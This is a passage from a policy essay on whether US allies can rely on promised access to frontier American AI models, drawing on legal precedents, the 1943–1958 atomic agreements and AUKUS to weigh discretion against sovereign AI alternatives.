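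The American arrangements are voluntary as well. When Google, Microsoft and xAI made agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements to match the administration's priorities. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* also reports that the centre had completed more than 40 assessments but still lacked permanent legal standing.

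These voluntary promises are more credible than the ones to Britain because the US government can retaliate if they are broken. A developer that refused to show a model to US officials would risk export controls like those of June, or the loss of government contracts. Britain cannot stop Anthropic from selling its models to Americans. Its institute offers skilled testers, which developers value, but not enough to defy the White House.

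The testing centre has been less stable than the promises made to it. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that by November the centre had a new name and no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. The White House had informally asked the centre's officials to report to a White House office. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. An ally that had to wait for the American review would therefore depend on a small office and might never see its findings.

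### Why governments have trouble binding themselves

Making the government a party to the deal is the obvious remedy, but the recipient then has to rely on the government's promise. In some ways, governments are less able than companies to make credible promises.

A British court decided a closely parallel case in 1921. During the First World War, British officials assured the Swedish owners of a ship, the *Amphitrite*, that it could leave port again if it brought approved cargo to Britain. The ship brought the cargo, but the authorities refused to let it leave. The owners sued and lost. The judge held that a government cannot bind itself in matters affecting the welfare of the state. Legislatures keep the same freedom. The British Parliament can repeal any earlier Act, and the US Congress can pass a law that conflicts with an earlier treaty. A US president can revoke a predecessor's executive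 order on the first day in office.

A government can still agree to pay compensation if it changes its mind. In the 1980s, American regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising them favourable accounting rules, which Congress abolished in 1989. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Congress was free to change the rules but that the government owed the banks damages. Damages might satisfy a company that had paid for access to AI models, but they would be poor compensation for a state that needed a model to defend its power grid. The memoranda through which governments usually agree on access also create no right to damages.

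American rules on AI exports changed with the administration. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing terms for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The Trump administration said that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule through a new one that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule drops the control on weights but requires a licence for advanced chips going to the United Arab Emirates, except in transactions that involve only preapproved entities. A state that had planned its data centres around the 2025 terms would have had to plan again, even if it preferred the new ones.

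### The atomic agreements of 1943 and 1944

Britain has had this experience with the United States before. In August 1943, Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined Britain's atomic bomb project with the much larger American one. Britain contributed its early research and sent many of its best scientists to the United States. The agreement let the American president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two men initialled a note providing that full collaboration on the military and commercial development of atomic energy "should continue after the defeat of Japan unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

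Both documents were secret, and few members of Congress knew of them. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When the British referred to the Hyde Park note, American officials could not find their copy. Someone had filed it among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because the project's British code name, "Tube Alloys", sounded related to ships.

Congress then passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after the senator who sponsored it, and President Harry Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. It forbade Americans to share secret atomic information with any foreign country, including Britain. The arrest that March of Alan Nunn May, a British physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union, had strengthened the case for secrecy. McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that Congress would not have passed the Act in that form if it had known about the wartime agreements. Because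 those agreements were secret, Congress could break the promise without knowing it existed.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 gave the United States a new reason to want technically capable allies. Congress amended the Act in 1958, and a Mutual Defence Agreement that July restored cooperation on weapons. The amended law allowed the most sensitive exchanges only with countries that had already made substantial progress on weapons themselves, so Britain regained full access only after showing that it could build them without American help.

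The 1958 agreement has lasted for more than six decades. It was based on a public statute, so Congress knew what it was permitting, and by then British laboratories were doing work that interested the Americans. It is hard to say which mattered more, because Britain gained both advantages at almost the same time.

### The AUKUS submarines

AUKUS is a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. In March 2023 their leaders said that the United States intended to sell Australia three nuclear-powered Virginia-class submarines from the early 2030s, and possibly two more. Congress authorised the transfer that December, but at least 270 days before the transfer the president must certify, among other things, that it will not degrade America's own undersea capabilities.

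Australia has agreed to contribute US$3 billion to American shipyards before it receives any submarines, and it made the first payment, of $500 million, in February 2025. At the time, the yards were building about 1.2 submarines of this class a year, and the US Navy estimated that they would need to build about 2.3 to supply both countries. The payments give Australia some influence over whether the condition is met, because faster production makes it easier for a president to certify that the United States can spare the submarines. But the decision will rest solely with a president who takes office in 2029 or later.

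Australia is better placed than Britain was in 1946 because it knows about the exception and can plan for it. A law also supports Australia's claim, whereas Britain had only a missing note. But a president is most likely to refuse certification if war seems close, when the submarines would be most valuable to Australia. The same could be true of access to AI models that can attack or defend computer networks.

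### Discretion and its price

The US government has serious reasons for keeping its discretion over access. Mythos 5 can find and exploit flaws in software, and officials told Politico that they wanted to secure American systems before sharing such models with partners. Each new recipient also adds a risk that a model will be leaked or misused. The developers' own security is imperfect. Leading laboratories are at or just below the third of five levels on a security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. CNBC's sources also mentioned the wish to stay ahead in AI, which is a less comfortable reason to give an ally.

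A government could lose a lot by making a promise with no exceptions. Suppose that sharing an ordinary model earns the United States 5 units of benefit in goodwill and cooperation, but that one model in twenty is dangerous and sharing it would do the country 200 units of harm. The United States would lose an average of 5.25 units per model if it promised to share everything, but would gain 4.75 if it could hold back the dangerous ones.

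Allies might accept that exception if they could be sure that the United States would apply it to only one model in twenty, but they cannot check this because the executive order's threshold is classified. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published powers to demand access to models for evaluation. Those powers could make a developer's position worse if the US government prohibited access that the EU required. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process set out in law.

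Politics could also widen access. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said in November 2026 that Australia and the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership should have priority access to the best American models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*. She thought the administration might change its position now that her party had won a majority in Congress. Allies should be wary of relying on such a change, since a later election could reverse it. Anthropic is considering training its models in Australia, but hosting the machines would not have protected Australians' access in June, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere.

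Several allies are therefore building alternatives. RUSI reports that a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK plans a "fully sovereign" British frontier model, and that the European Commission has proposed measures to build European AI infrastructure. Other countries may rely more on models with openly available weights, many of them Chinese, which no government can switch off once downloaded. RUSI doubts that full independence is possible. A British model would probably still run on American-designed chips, which the United States can also restrict.

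A mediocre alternative can still be worth building. Suppose the state has already paid for promised access worth 30 and has a 60% chance of receiving it, for an average of 18. A national model would cost 6 and be worth 12 if the access failed. If the model served only as insurance, the average after costs would fall to 16.8. But if having it made the United States less willing to lose the state as a partner and raised the chance of access to 75%, the average would be 19.5. Britain's bomb seems to have had this effect by 1958, but it took more than a decade to build.
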